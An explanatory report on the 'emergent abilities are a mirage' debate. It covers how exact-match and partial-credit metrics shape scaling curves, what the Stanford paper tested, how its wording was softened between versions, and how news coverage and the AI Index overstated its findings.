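# Overreadings of the claim that emergent abilities are a mirage

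## What an emergent ability was said to be, and how tests are scored

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to continue any passage it is given. Developers usually train a model in several sizes, and the bigger versions do better on most tests. On some tests, though, every small version fails and a bigger one succeeds. By 2022 researchers were calling abilities that appeared this way "emergent", and some worried that if a model could pick up arithmetic unexpectedly, a later model might pick up something dangerous in the same way.

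Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), three researchers at Stanford University, disputed the pattern a year later in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that the suddenness often comes from how researchers score the answers. Readers soon went further and concluded from the mirage paper that capabilities are predictable, that nothing new appears as models grow, and that developers will see dangerous abilities coming. Whether any of this follows depends on what "emergent" originally meant and on the details of how tests are scored.

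### Tokens, scale and loss

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are chunks such as a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a few digits. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Different models split numbers into tokens differently. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) compares models that have a single token for "147" with one that splits numbers into single digits. In the tests in *Tokenization counts* (2024), OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read numbers of seven to nine digits as three tokens. A token can therefore be one digit or several, which matters when scoring arithmetic.

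Scale refers to the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), the amount of training text, and the compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). A common rule of thumb for compute is six operations per parameter per token of text. Much of the early evidence comes from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Its largest version has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10²³ operations.

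Cross-entropy loss measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the correct next token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −log p. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, 0.11 for 0.9, and 0 for 1. The model's overall loss is the average over many tokens, and lower is better. The loss is sensitive to small changes in probability. For example, it falls when the probability of the correct token rises from 0.01 to 0.02, even though the model will still almost always write something else.

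A scaling law is a formula, fitted to data, that relates this loss to scale. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that when neither data nor training time is the bottleneck, loss follows L = (k/N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters and k is a fitted constant. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. Halving the loss would take roughly nine thousand times as many parameters, if the formula held that far. Some of the trends they measured ran smoothly over more than seven orders of magnitude. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises treating such a law as a local empirical model, since the slope can differ from one regime to another. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), nobody has yet satisfactorily explained why the loss follows a power law at all.

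The formula predicts a model's average loss on general text, not the share of addition problems the model will get right.

### The 2022 definition

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), at the AI company Anthropic, observed in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that general performance improves predictably with scale, while performance on a specific task can jump without warning. They compared this to weather, where seasonal averages are easier to forecast than any one day. A single task is a tiny slice of everything a model might be asked to write, so performance on it can change fast while the average loss barely moves.

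Their leading example was three-digit addition. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the model with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. These figures come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. The jump was smaller in a family of Google models that write computer programs. The share of programs that solved the problem rose from 6% to 13% as the model roughly doubled in size, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase.

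A few months later, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave the definition that the field still uses, which counts an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. From this they inferred that nobody could have predicted such an ability by simply extrapolating the smaller models' results. On a graph of score against scale, an emergent ability appears as a line that stays close to the score for random guessing up to some threshold of scale, then climbs well above that score.

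An explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) points out that Wei and colleagues' formal definition includes neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although their claims depend on both. Read literally, the definition would cover an ability that grew from nothing in tiny steps. Wei and colleagues clearly did not intend this, because they listed tasks with smooth improvement separately.

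Many of the tasks Wei and colleagues sorted came from BIG-Bench, a standard set of test problems to which 450 researchers contributed 204 tasks, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*. The tasks range from linguistics and biology to social bias and software development. The BIG-Bench team had already noticed that tasks scale in different ways, and had labelled some high in "linearity" and others high in "breakthroughness", as Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) recount in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*. Wei and colleagues went through 210 tasks by hand. They listed 25 as emergent with GPT-3 or Google's LaMDA, including unscrambling words and identifying irony, and more as emergent only with PaLM, a larger Google model. About 40 fitted no category, some because they had too few test questions to show a trend. The sorting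 took judgement, since there is no agreed line for "near-random", as Wei and colleagues acknowledged. Two of them labelled the tasks together and kept the labels on which they both felt confident. They classed "modified arithmetic" as emergent but put "simple arithmetic" on the smooth list.

The size at which an ability appears also varies between models. Wei and colleagues found 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance while GPT-3 with 175 billion did not, and they suggested better training data as one possible reason. Addition has since appeared in much smaller models. *Modular Arithmetic* reports that models with 7 to 9 billion parameters got between 98.5% and 100% of simple additions right. A model of about that size in the GPT-3 family could hardly do three-digit addition, though it was tested on different sums.

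### Three claims in one word

Rogers and Luccioni, in *Position* (2023), found at least four meanings of "emergent" in research on language models. Two are nearly opposites: a property the model shows without explicit training for it, and a property it learned from its training data. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, also found the word applied both to sudden jumps and to abilities that nobody trained for. They would prefer to reserve it for an older sense from the study of complex systems. The 2022 usage persists in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which notes that the suddenness is contested.

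Even in the 2022 sense, someone who calls an ability emergent is making three claims: that the change is sharp, that it is unpredictable, and that the ability is new. Schaeffer and colleagues name sharpness and unpredictability as the two defining properties. Newness is part of the 2022 definition, which requires that smaller models lack the ability. Three-digit addition can illustrate all three claims.

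The change is sharp in that accuracy rises from 8% to 80% between one GPT-3 model and the next. But GPT-3 came in only eight sizes, with none between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the steepest part of the curve is a line between two points. Rogers and Luccioni suspect that models of intermediate size would have shown a smooth transition. Where the jump occurs is also a matter of judgment. Wei and colleagues put the emergence of three-digit addition and subtraction in GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters, the size at which Ganguli and colleagues report 8% accuracy on addition.

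Suppose someone in 2020 had seen only the GPT-3 models below 6 billion parameters, each of which got more than 99% of the sums wrong. Those scores would have given no reason to expect 80% accuracy at 175 billion parameters rather than 5%, or to expect success at any size. This unpredictability depends on what an observer can work out beforehand and from which data, so it can change when the observer gets better data or a better method, even if the models stay the same.

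An ability counts as new because of what the model can do. The small models could not add three-digit numbers, and the largest one mostly could. The largest model may carry digits by a procedure that the small ones lack, or it may do what they do with fewer mistakes. Either could produce the same accuracy score.

Sharpness, unpredictability and newness are separate claims, and one can be true without the others. Water freezes abruptly at a known temperature, so a sharp change can be predictable. In CSET's example, a professional basketball player has abilities he lacked at the age of five but gained them through small improvements, so something new can arrive gradually. A gentle curve can also bend where nobody expected it to, so a gradual change can be unpredictable. Evidence against sharpness is therefore not by itself evidence against unpredictability or newness, and the rest of this report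 treats the three separately.

### Marking a wrong sum

A metric is the rule that turns a model's outputs into a score. The mirage dispute mostly concerns four metrics, two of which are all-or-nothing and two of which give partial credit.

Exact match gives 1 if the model's whole answer is identical to the correct one and 0 otherwise. Quanta Magazine uses the example of 100 plus 278, which equals 378. Answers of 376 and −9.34 would both score 0, even though 376 is much closer.

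Token edit distance counts the tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the right one. A perfect answer scores zero, and higher scores are worse. Schaeffer and colleagues plot the negative of this number so that better models appear higher on the graph. If every digit and symbol is its own token, 376 is one edit away from 378, and −9.34 is five edits away.

| Model's answer to 100 + 278 | Exact match | Token edit distance |
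|---|---|---|
| 378 | 1 | 0 |
| 376 | 0 | 1 |
| 478 | 0 | 1 |
| −9.34 | 0 | 5 |

The row for 478 shows a limit of the measure. That answer is off by a hundred and 376 is off by two, yet both have a distance of 1, because the metric compares strings, not numerical values. The result also depends on how the model splits numbers into tokens. If it writes three-digit answers as single tokens, every wrong one is one replacement away from the correct answer, so on this sum they all get the same score.

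Multiple choice grade is used when a model picks from a list of options. It is 1 if the model puts its highest probability on the correct option and 0 otherwise. With two options, a model scores 0 if it gives the correct one a probability of 0.10 or 0.49, but 1 if that probability is 0.51.

The Brier score uses the same probabilities but changes smoothly as they change. With two options, it is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model assigned to the correct option, averaged over the questions, and lower is better. Probabilities of 0.10, 0.49 and 0.51 give Brier scores of 0.81, 0.26 and 0.24. Most of the improvement comes between the first two, where multiple choice grade stays at 0. Moving from 0.49 to 0.51 raises the grade to 1 but lowers the Brier score by only 0.02.

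Wei and colleagues had already warned before 2023 that exact match on long answers could make a build-up of small improvements look like emergence. On six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, they found that cross-entropy loss was already falling across the model sizes at which the usual scores stayed near chance. They then tried scores that give partial credit for overlapping words on three tasks where the model writes out an answer, and the jumps remained. They concluded that harsh scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, partly because jumps also appear on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get slightly wrong. That last reason is weaker than it looks, because a model choosing between options can also improve for a long time without any change in its grade, as the step from 0.10 to 0.49 shows.

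## What the mirage paper tested and what each version claims

Wei and colleagues had suspected that exact match could make steady progress look like a jump, and the BIG-Bench team had noticed that cross-entropy loss did not jump on tasks where accuracy did. Schaeffer and colleagues expressed the suspicion as a formula and tested its predictions on GPT-3, on published BIG-Bench results, and on image models, where as far as they knew nobody had reported sudden jumps.

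### From loss to exact match

The derivation starts from a scaling law like the one Kaplan and colleagues fitted. Suppose that a model's loss per token, L, falls as a power of its number of parameters, N:

L = (N/c)^α

Here c is a positive constant and α is negative, so the loss shrinks as N grows. Schaeffer and colleagues use this form for illustration. Their argument depends on the loss falling smoothly, not on this exact form.

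Since the loss on a token is −log p, undoing the logarithm gives the probability of the correct token:

p = e^(−L)

Now suppose the answer is n tokens long and the metric is exact match, so that all n tokens have to be right. If getting one token right has no bearing on getting the others right, the chance of a perfect answer is p multiplied by itself n times:

exact match ≈ p^n = e^(−nL)

Token edit distance is roughly the number of wrong tokens, and on average that is the answer's length times the error rate:

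wrong tokens ≈ n(1 − p)

Real edit distances run a little higher because a model can also write too many or too few tokens. The number of wrong tokens changes in proportion to the error rate, but exact match does not, because it raises p to a power that increases with the length of the answer. This is why Schaeffer and colleagues call exact match a nonlinear metric and edit distance an approximately linear one.

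An example with invented losses shows the effect. Four models are each ten times the size of the one before, and the loss halves at each step. The task has ten-token answers.

| Parameters | Loss per token | Chance a token is right | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.0 | 37% | 0.005% | 6.3 |
| 10 billion | 0.5 | 61% | 0.7% | 3.9 |
| 100 billion | 0.25 | 78% | 8% | 2.2 |
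| 1,000 billion | 0.125 | 88% | 29% | 1.2 |

On an ordinary graph, the exact-match scores look like an emergent ability. The two smallest models score near zero, the third slightly higher, and the fourth much higher. The number of wrong tokens falls at every step, and it falls most between the two smallest models, where exact match seems to show no improvement. Yet the loss halves at every step from one model to the next.

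When answers are longer, accuracy rises at larger model sizes. In this example, a model needs about 3.4 billion parameters to get a one-token answer right half the time, about 710 billion for a five-token answer, and about 7 trillion for a ten-token answer. A test of only ten-token answers on models of up to 10 billion parameters would show failure throughout, even though the largest model would get 61% of single tokens right.

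The weakest step, from p to p^n, assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues concede in a footnote that they are not, but keep the assumption because the resulting curves resemble the published ones. In an appendix they also treat the error rate as the same for every token, which they call "empirically false", and make another approximation that they say "would make most mathematicians cry".

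The assumption that errors are independent can greatly change the predicted exact-match score. The 10-billion model in the table gets 61% of its tokens right. If its errors are independent, it gets all ten tokens of an answer right 0.7% of the time. If it instead answers 61% of the questions perfectly and gets every token wrong on the rest, it has the same share of correct tokens and the same average of 3.9 wrong tokens per answer, but its exact-match score is 61%. Real arithmetic presumably falls between these extremes, since one missed carry can spoil several digits. The formula is better for describing a mechanism than for calculating scores.

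Exact match also doesn't create a steep curve by itself. GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8% at 13 billion parameters to 80% at 175 billion. The formula implies that the loss on the answer tokens fell about elevenfold, whatever the length of the answer, while the model grew about thirteenfold. Under Kaplan and colleagues' law for general text, that much growth lowers the loss by only 18%. So if the formula is even roughly right, GPT-3 was improving at addition far faster than at predicting text in general. The improvement may still have been smooth. But the formula starts from the falling loss on a task and doesn't explain why the loss falls so fast on some tasks.

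### Scores too small to measure

A model that can answer a small share of questions correctly may still score zero on a test with few questions. Schaeffer and colleagues illustrate this with coin tosses. After one toss, the observed rate of heads can only be 0 or 1, and after two it can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. They define a test's resolution as the smallest difference in score it can register. A test of 100 questions has a resolution of 1%, so no model can score between 0 and 1% on it.

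The 10-billion model in the example has a true exact-match rate of 0.7%, so it will score zero on about half of all 100-question tests. The 1-billion model will score zero on more than 99% of them. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one correct answer, a researcher would need about 440 questions for the 10-billion model and about 66,000 for the 1-billion model.

Partial credit provides more information from the same answers. A hundred ten-token answers contain a thousand tokens, of which the 1-billion-parameter model should get about 370 right and the 10-billion-parameter model about 610. Counting correct tokens would easily separate the two models, while exact match could give both zero.

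Under the 2022 definition, smaller models lack an emergent ability, but a score of zero may mean only that correct answers are too rare to show up in the test. Still, a model that gets one answer in 22,000 right is useless for arithmetic, and testing it on more questions will not settle whether it "has" the ability.

Data is also scarce at the other end of the graph, where the steep part of the curve has few points because developers have trained few large models. The Decoder's early article on the paper, *AI's most puzzling aspect has just been challenged*, quotes Schaeffer and colleagues listing too few large models as a cause of the mirage, along with the metric and too little test data. In later versions of the paper, this cause is still in the derivation but no longer in the introduction's summary.

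### Arithmetic with four GPT-3 models

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested GPT-3, partly because its arithmetic was among the best-known examples of emergence and partly because outsiders could query it. In March 2023 OpenAI offered the public four sizes, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The researchers asked each one to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt.

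"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" made three predictions. Switching from accuracy to token edit distance should turn the jump in performance into a gradual improvement. Adding test questions should show that small models score above zero even on accuracy. As answers get longer, accuracy should shrink by a roughly constant factor per digit, while edit distance should grow by a roughly constant amount.

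All three predictions held. Under exact match, the models showed a jump on answers of four or five digits. When the same outputs were scored by edit distance, performance improved gradually with model size. With extra test questions, every model scored above chance on both tasks. As the formula implies, accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, and edit distance changed roughly in proportion to length.

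The researchers scored the same model outputs with both metrics, so the difference between the two graphs can only come from the scoring. This is strong evidence that exact match exaggerated the jump on these two tasks.

The result is weaker evidence that the underlying improvement was smooth. It comes from four models, and the fourth has 26 times as many parameters as the third. A line through the four points looks smooth, but it would not show an abrupt change between those two sizes. Every model beat chance, but a random guess at a four-digit number is right only about once in 9,000 tries, so a model can beat chance comfortably and still fail almost every time.

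Critics also questioned how the mirage paper chose its more forgiving metrics. In an online discussion of the first abstract by Schaeffer and colleagues, one commenter objected that benchmark designers had picked accuracy before anyone knew how models would scale, whereas the paper chose edit distance, and a different measure on other tasks, after the jumps were known. Another commenter replied that partial credit for nearly right answers is an ordinary idea that somebody could easily have had without hearing of emergence. He expected the same measures to keep showing gradual progress on most benchmarks.

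The reply seems right but incomplete. Edit distance is not a contrived metric, and the objection doesn't apply to the result with extra questions, where the researchers kept accuracy as the metric and only measured it better. But choosing a metric because it should give a smooth curve, and then getting one, is a less demanding test than using a metric fixed in advance.

### BIG-Bench and LaMDA

Most of the other models with claimed emergent abilities were closed to outsiders, so for the second test Schaeffer and colleagues used published BIG-Bench results. They reasoned that if a model family really gains an ability suddenly, the jump should appear under every reasonable metric, whereas a jump created by the metric should appear under only some.

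To search the results they used an emergence score, which the BIG-Bench team had devised. It divides the gap between a model family's best and worst results by the typical change from one model size to the next:

emergence score = ± (highest result − lowest result) / √(median squared change between neighbouring sizes)

The score is positive if the highest result comes from a larger model than the lowest. It is high when most steps between successive models are small and one is very large. Four models with results of 1, 1, 2 and 80 get a score of 79. Results of 1, 5, 15 and 80 get only 7.9, even though the last step is still 65 points, because the median step is 10 points instead of 1. A little improvement before a jump can therefore lower the score sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues say that the score only suggests emergence, so they repeated the analysis on the tasks that Wei had labelled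 by hand.

At most 5 of 39 metrics in BIG-Bench showed possible emergence according to the emergence score. In the hand-labelled data, 4 did, and the two all-or-nothing metrics, multiple choice grade and exact match, accounted for more than 92% of the cases of emergence.

How much the 92% means also depends on what share of all BIG-Bench results use those two metrics. If most tasks use them, most claimed jumps will occur under them whatever the explanation for the jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues have a partial answer, because BIG-Bench often scores a task by several metrics, so the lack of jumps under the others is some evidence for their view. The comparison is most convincing where the task and the model stay the same and only the metric changes.

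They could make that comparison for LaMDA because BIG-Bench had published its outputs. They picked tasks on which LaMDA showed a jump under multiple choice grade and rescored the outputs with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. This extends the argument beyond long answers to tasks where the model only has to choose an option.

Switching to a continuous metric such as the Brier score does not always remove a threshold. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports tipping points on two exam-style benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval, under both accuracy and the Brier score. Its graphs plot performance against training loss, so they do not directly conflict with the smoother Brier score curves plotted against model size.

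Schaeffer and colleagues also raise the possibility that some of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench are due to chance, since anyone who searches enough combinations of task, metric and model family will find a few that jump by chance. They estimate that BIG-Bench offers about a million combinations, from at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families. Those figures multiply to 88,000, so the estimate looks roughly ten times too high, but the concern also applies at the lower number. They do not calculate how many of the claimed abilities chance would explain.

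### Making jumps in image models

In the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to produce jumps in image models rather than remove them from language models.

The researchers first trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then try to rebuild it, on CIFAR100, a standard collection of small photographs. As the networks grew, the average error in the rebuilt images fell smoothly. The researchers then invented a harsher metric, the share of images whose error was below a fixed cutoff. For certain cutoffs, the same networks now seemed to suddenly gain the ability to rebuild images.

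The mirage paper reports a similar test on transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, trained to classify handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose with network size in the usual way, but a jump appeared when a network had to classify a whole group correctly to earn any credit. An older type of image network gave the same result on handwritten digits. The arithmetic is the same as for the ten-token answer. A network that is right on 80% of single images gets all five in a group right about 33% of the time, and one that is right on 95% does so about 77% of the time.

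These experiments show that a metric can create an apparent jump in networks that are improving gradually, but they cannot show that any particular published jump arose this way. With the image models, the researchers could see the smooth curve before they distorted it. With most of the language models, whether such a curve exists is what's in dispute.

### What the tests left out

No test in the mirage paper predicts a larger model's performance from that of smaller models. Schaeffer and colleagues make five formal predictions, three for GPT-3 and two for BIG-Bench, all about the effect of the metric, the number of questions or the length of the answer. For example, they predict a model's performance on five-digit answers from the same model's performance on one-digit answers.

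The researchers do not report a held-out forecast, in which they would have fitted a curve to the three smaller GPT-3 models and predicted the score at 175 billion parameters before looking at the largest model. They call the improvement "smooth, continuous, predictable". The first two words describe the shape of curves they had already plotted, but "predictable" is a stronger claim than the experiments support. Their evidence therefore bears directly on sharpness and only indirectly on unpredictability. Schaeffer took up forecasting with other co-authors in 2024.

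They also could not examine several of the models that had prompted the debate. Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla were private, and the paper's limitations section lists all three. This is a sizeable gap, because Wei and colleagues had listed many abilities that emerged only with PaLM. The paper does not show that its findings about GPT-3 and LaMDA apply to other language models, though they may well do so.

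Another limitation, which Schaeffer and colleagues note, is that the metric people should care about depends on human preferences. They knew of no study of whether human judgement itself has thresholds. Someone using a calculator doesn't want an answer that is one digit off. If a user needs the whole answer to be correct, exact match measures what the user wants, and a jump in exact match is a jump in usefulness, even if accuracy on every token improved gradually.

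Finally, none of the tests involved looking inside a language model to see whether larger models add numbers by a different procedure. The tests therefore didn't examine newness, the third claim implied by the word "emergent". Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, observe that the whole dispute over metrics is based on benchmark curves.

### How the wording changed

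The mirage paper exists in several versions, and people who cite it for strong conclusions are sometimes citing sentences that the researchers later softened.

In the abstract of the first version, from April 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that earlier reports of emergence "are creations of the researcher's analyses" and do not reflect deep changes in how models behave, though they hedged this with "suggests". They made some bolder statements in the second version, then backed away from several of them in the text published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in December 2023.

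| Subject | Second version | NeurIPS text |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the metric | "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities" | "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" |
| Earlier claims of emergence | "might likely be a mirage" | "some" of them "appear to be mirages" |
| What a researcher does | emergent abilities "are induced by the researcher" | they "can be induced by the researcher" |

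The change from "likely wholly" to "possibly" and "some" greatly narrows the claim. A reader could reasonably conclude from the earlier wording that the paper explains nearly all emergent abilities, but under the later wording it perhaps explains some of them and leaves the rest open.

The last row of the table comes from a discussion of a rival explanation. Caballero and colleagues had proposed that the scaling law itself can break, so that a model family follows one power law up to a certain size and a different one beyond it. On that view, some jumps are real. In the second version, Schaeffer and colleagues only contrasted their own account with this one. In the NeurIPS text, they added that "both explanations could be true" and that some abilities might genuinely appear abruptly. Michaud and colleagues suggest that models learn language in discrete pieces and that a task may need several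 pieces together. Schaeffer and colleagues gave this hypothesis one dismissive sentence in the second version, about "strong data assumptions", but called it very interesting and worth more study in the NeurIPS text.

Schaeffer and colleagues did not soften every claim in the NeurIPS version. In the abstract, they still attribute emergent abilities to the choice of metric "rather than" to fundamental changes in models with scale. They also say that linear or continuous metrics produce "predictable" changes in performance. That word is missing from the first version's abstract, where they wrote only about choosing a metric that shows a jump or one that does not. It does appear in their 2023 workshop abstract, which omits the contrast with fundamental changes. In the body of the NeurIPS text, they still state that three factors can "fully" explain sharp and unpredictable changes: the metric,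 too few test questions and too few large models.

The abstracts of the first version and the NeurIPS text both contain the hedged conclusion that emergence "may not be" a fundamental property of scaling. Schaeffer also writes on his web page about the paper that emergent abilities "may be" a mirage.

In both the second version and the NeurIPS text, the researchers say that nothing in the paper should be read as claiming that large language models cannot display emergent abilities. TechTalks' *Are the emergent abilities of LLMs like GPT-4 a mirage?* (2023) reported the same disclaimer on 17 May, before the second version appeared, so it was not a later concession to critics or reviewers. In the NeurIPS text, the disclaimer opens the limitations section on the ninth page, and the abstract does not mention it.

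## How the claim was reported and cited after 2023

The preprint came out in late April 2023, although Schaeffer wrote in his announcement that the researchers "had meant to keep this under wraps for a couple weeks". He asked whether the researcher's own choices might better explain emergent abilities. The paper's title is also a question. The Decoder was also cautious in an early news report, writing that the abilities "may be more of a metric-induced mirage than a real phenomenon".

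Later accounts agree with the paper that harsh scoring can make gradual improvement look sudden. They differ on what this implies, and some of the differences come from the researchers themselves.

### A question becomes a statement

The researchers' own university published a firmer version of the claim ten days after the preprint. *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), drops the question mark in the preprint's title. Its subheading attributes to Stanford researchers the view that large language models "are not greater than the sum of their parts".

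The line under the headline is based on Schaeffer's comment to Katharine Miller, who wrote the article, that bigger models perform better but "we don't have evidence" of a whole exceeding its parts. He was reporting a lack of evidence, but the line presents this as a finding about the models.

The phrase also refers to a different kind of emergence, the older idea from the study of complex systems that a whole is greater than its parts. CSET argues that every ability of a neural network is emergent in that sense, because programmers design only the network's simple structure and its training procedure. The mirage paper tested how scores change with model size, and its experiments don't show whether anyone could explain a network by studying its parts.

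Some of the strong statements came from Schaeffer and colleagues themselves. Miller quotes Schaeffer as saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric", which is as strong as anything in the paper. Even the softened NeurIPS text has a figure caption that opens by stating that emergent abilities "are created by the researcher's chosen metrics". A reader who concluded that emergent abilities don't exist could cite that caption, although Schaeffer and colleagues disown the conclusion in their limitations section.

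Much of the article is accurate. Miller explains exact match correctly and credits the BIG-Bench team with raising the metric explanation first. She was also responding to a real exaggeration. CSET cites the claim, made in a voiceover on the television programme 60 Minutes, that some AI systems "are teaching themselves skills". No scientific definition of emergence had ever included this.

Her account of the image experiments is less reliable. She writes that vision researchers don't use the harsh metrics that language researchers use, which seems to explain why nobody had reported jumps in image models. Schaeffer and colleagues say only that they knew of no such reports. Ordinary accuracy in image classification is harsh in the same way as multiple choice grade, since a network gets full credit for the right label and nothing for a near miss. In the paper's experiments, this accuracy rose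 gradually as the networks grew, and a jump appeared only when a network had to classify a whole group of images correctly. So an all-or-nothing metric can produce a jump, but it doesn't always.

The article ends with a claim about artificial general intelligence, which none of the experiments concerned.

### Twenty-nine metrics or thirty-nine

Stanford HAI reported that the researchers examined 29 metrics and found no emergent properties under 25 of them. The second version of the paper and the NeurIPS text both give the total as 39, with emergence under four or at most five, and the chart in both lists 39 names. HAI's article appeared two weeks before the second version, so the figure of 29 may come from the first version, or it may be a mistake for 39.

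The discrepancy makes little difference to the argument. Twenty-five out of 29 is 86%, and 35 out of 39 is 90%, so the later figures are slightly better for the paper.

In HAI's next sentence, which matters more, Miller writes that the other 25 metrics reveal "a continuous, linear growth in model abilities" as models get bigger. The paper makes the weaker claim that no pairing of task and model family showed an emergent ability under those metrics. Scores that barely change or that fluctuate would also lack a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues looked for smooth improvement in GPT-3's arithmetic and on a few LaMDA tasks, and did not establish it for every other metric in BIG-Bench.

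The paper also uses "linear" differently, to describe a metric that changes in proportion to the error rate per token. Such a metric need not follow a straight line as models grow. In the invented example of ten-token answers, the expected number of wrong tokens fell by 2.4, then 1.7, then 1.0 with each tenfold increase in model size.

A year later, HAI's annual survey of the field, AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), included a section headed "Challenging the Notion of Emergent Behavior". It reports emergent abilities on only five of 39 "benchmarks". The total of 39 is correct, but it counts metrics, and BIG-Bench is a single benchmark.

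Because of this slip, someone reading the AI Index would conclude that sudden jumps had turned up on five of 39 tests. Wei and colleagues listed 25 BIG-Bench tasks as emergent with GPT-3 or LaMDA alone, and The Decoder mentions a Google researcher's tally of 137 emergent abilities across benchmarks. The mirage paper found that most of the claimed abilities appear under the same two scoring rules, not that there were only five abilities.

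The fraction is hard to interpret even when it is correctly described as a share of metrics. Three of the 39 metrics are named "accuracy", "avg_acc" and "mean_accuracy", and five others have names containing the word "gender". Some metrics seem to have been written for a single task, and a metric that applies to one task has few chances to show a jump. So jumps could be absent from 34 metrics and still occur on a large share of the tasks.

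Communications of the ACM, the magazine of a professional society for computer scientists, also printed HAI's original figures, 29 and 25, in *Is It Possible to Truly Understand Performance in LLMs?* The article used these figures even though it came out well after the NeurIPS text, since it mentions a paper from July 2024. Both it and HAI's article quote Schaeffer as calling the remaining four metrics "sharp, deforming, non-continuous". In HAI's article, Miller then explains in her own words that exact match treats an error of one digit like an error of a billion digits. The later article has nearly the same explanation inside the quotation marks, as Schaeffer's. He may have said it to both writers, but the matching figures suggest that the second article drew on the first.

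### The award and the dissenters

In December 2023, NeurIPS (2023) announced an award for the mirage paper, one of two outstanding papers in the conference's main track (The Decoder, 2023). The other was about checking whether a machine learning system leaks private data.

The award is good evidence that experts valued the work, but it gives little support to the strongest readings of it, because NeurIPS published the version with the softened wording.

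Quanta Magazine covered the paper in February 2024 and, unlike HAI, asked people who disagreed. The reporter gives a strong version of the Stanford group's argument, in which the abilities are neither sudden nor unpredictable and their sudden appearance is "just a consequence" of how researchers measure performance. Sanmi Koyejo, the senior author, is more cautious in the quotations. In his view, the choice of measurement contributes as much to strong claims of emergence as the models' behaviour does, so the metric is not the whole explanation. He also calls the transition "much more predictable than people give it credit for", but he doesn't say that anyone can predict it.

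Below its headline, Quanta writes that emergent abilities "actually develop gradually and predictably, depending on how you measure them". The final clause undercuts the claim before it. In their paper's discussion section, Schaeffer and colleagues write that a researcher's choice of metric can make an emergent ability appear or disappear. Since the gradual curve and the steep one are both correct summaries of the same outputs, this gives no reason to treat the gradual curve as what "actually" happens and the steep one as an illusion.

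Four outside researchers gave Quanta reasons for doubt, some stronger than others. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, pointed out that the paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will improve abruptly, or when. In that sense, she said, the abilities are still unpredictable. Her objection is hard to answer from the paper, which contains no forecast for a larger model. For a user who needs exact answers, the gradual improvement in edit distance is useful only if somebody can use it to predict when exact answers will become common.

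Jason Wei, by then at OpenAI, defended the earlier reports by arguing that in arithmetic only the right answer matters. His argument is a reason to score by exact match, but it does not rebut the mirage paper's explanation of the jump.

Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, told Quanta that "we can't say that all of these jumps are a mirage," because discontinuities also appear with continuous metrics and on single-step tasks. The article cites no study in support, but other researchers later found thresholds under the Brier score when they plotted performance against training loss, which is at least the kind of result he described. Xia "Ben" Hu of Rice University expected that larger future models would borrow knowledge from other tasks and other models, so that changing the metric would no longer explain the jumps away. Quanta reports no evidence for this guess.

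Quanta also separates the question of newness from the others. According to the reporter, no one disputes that large enough models can complete tasks that smaller ones can't. Neither HAI's article nor the AI Index has an equivalent sentence.

Quanta's arithmetic example contains two errors, one on each side of the debate. The reporter writes that GPT-3 became able to add "as if with the flip of a switch" at 13 billion parameters. In OpenAI's original results, the model of that size got 8% of three-digit sums right. The reporter also writes that the Stanford group rescored "the same task", three-digit addition, but they used four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication. Rescoring three-digit sums may well have given the same result, but the group did not rescore that jump, which is the best known in the debate.

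### What the researchers added in interviews

Brando Miranda's account is mostly narrower than the headlines. In April 2024 he told AIhub, a website about AI research, that the jump "is a big function of the metric", but he did not say that the metric was the only cause. He acknowledged that people often want to measure accuracy, and suggested that they look for metrics close to the one they care about but without the sharpness. He compared partial credit to school exams, where a pupil who forgets to carry a one still gets some marks. He also complained that researchers sometimes overclaim, and hoped the paper would make readers more sceptical.

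Miranda went further than the paper on one point. He said the formula predicts sharp jumps even when the answer is a single token, because accuracy is then e^(−L), an exponential function of the loss. The paper presents the effect as appearing on longer answers.

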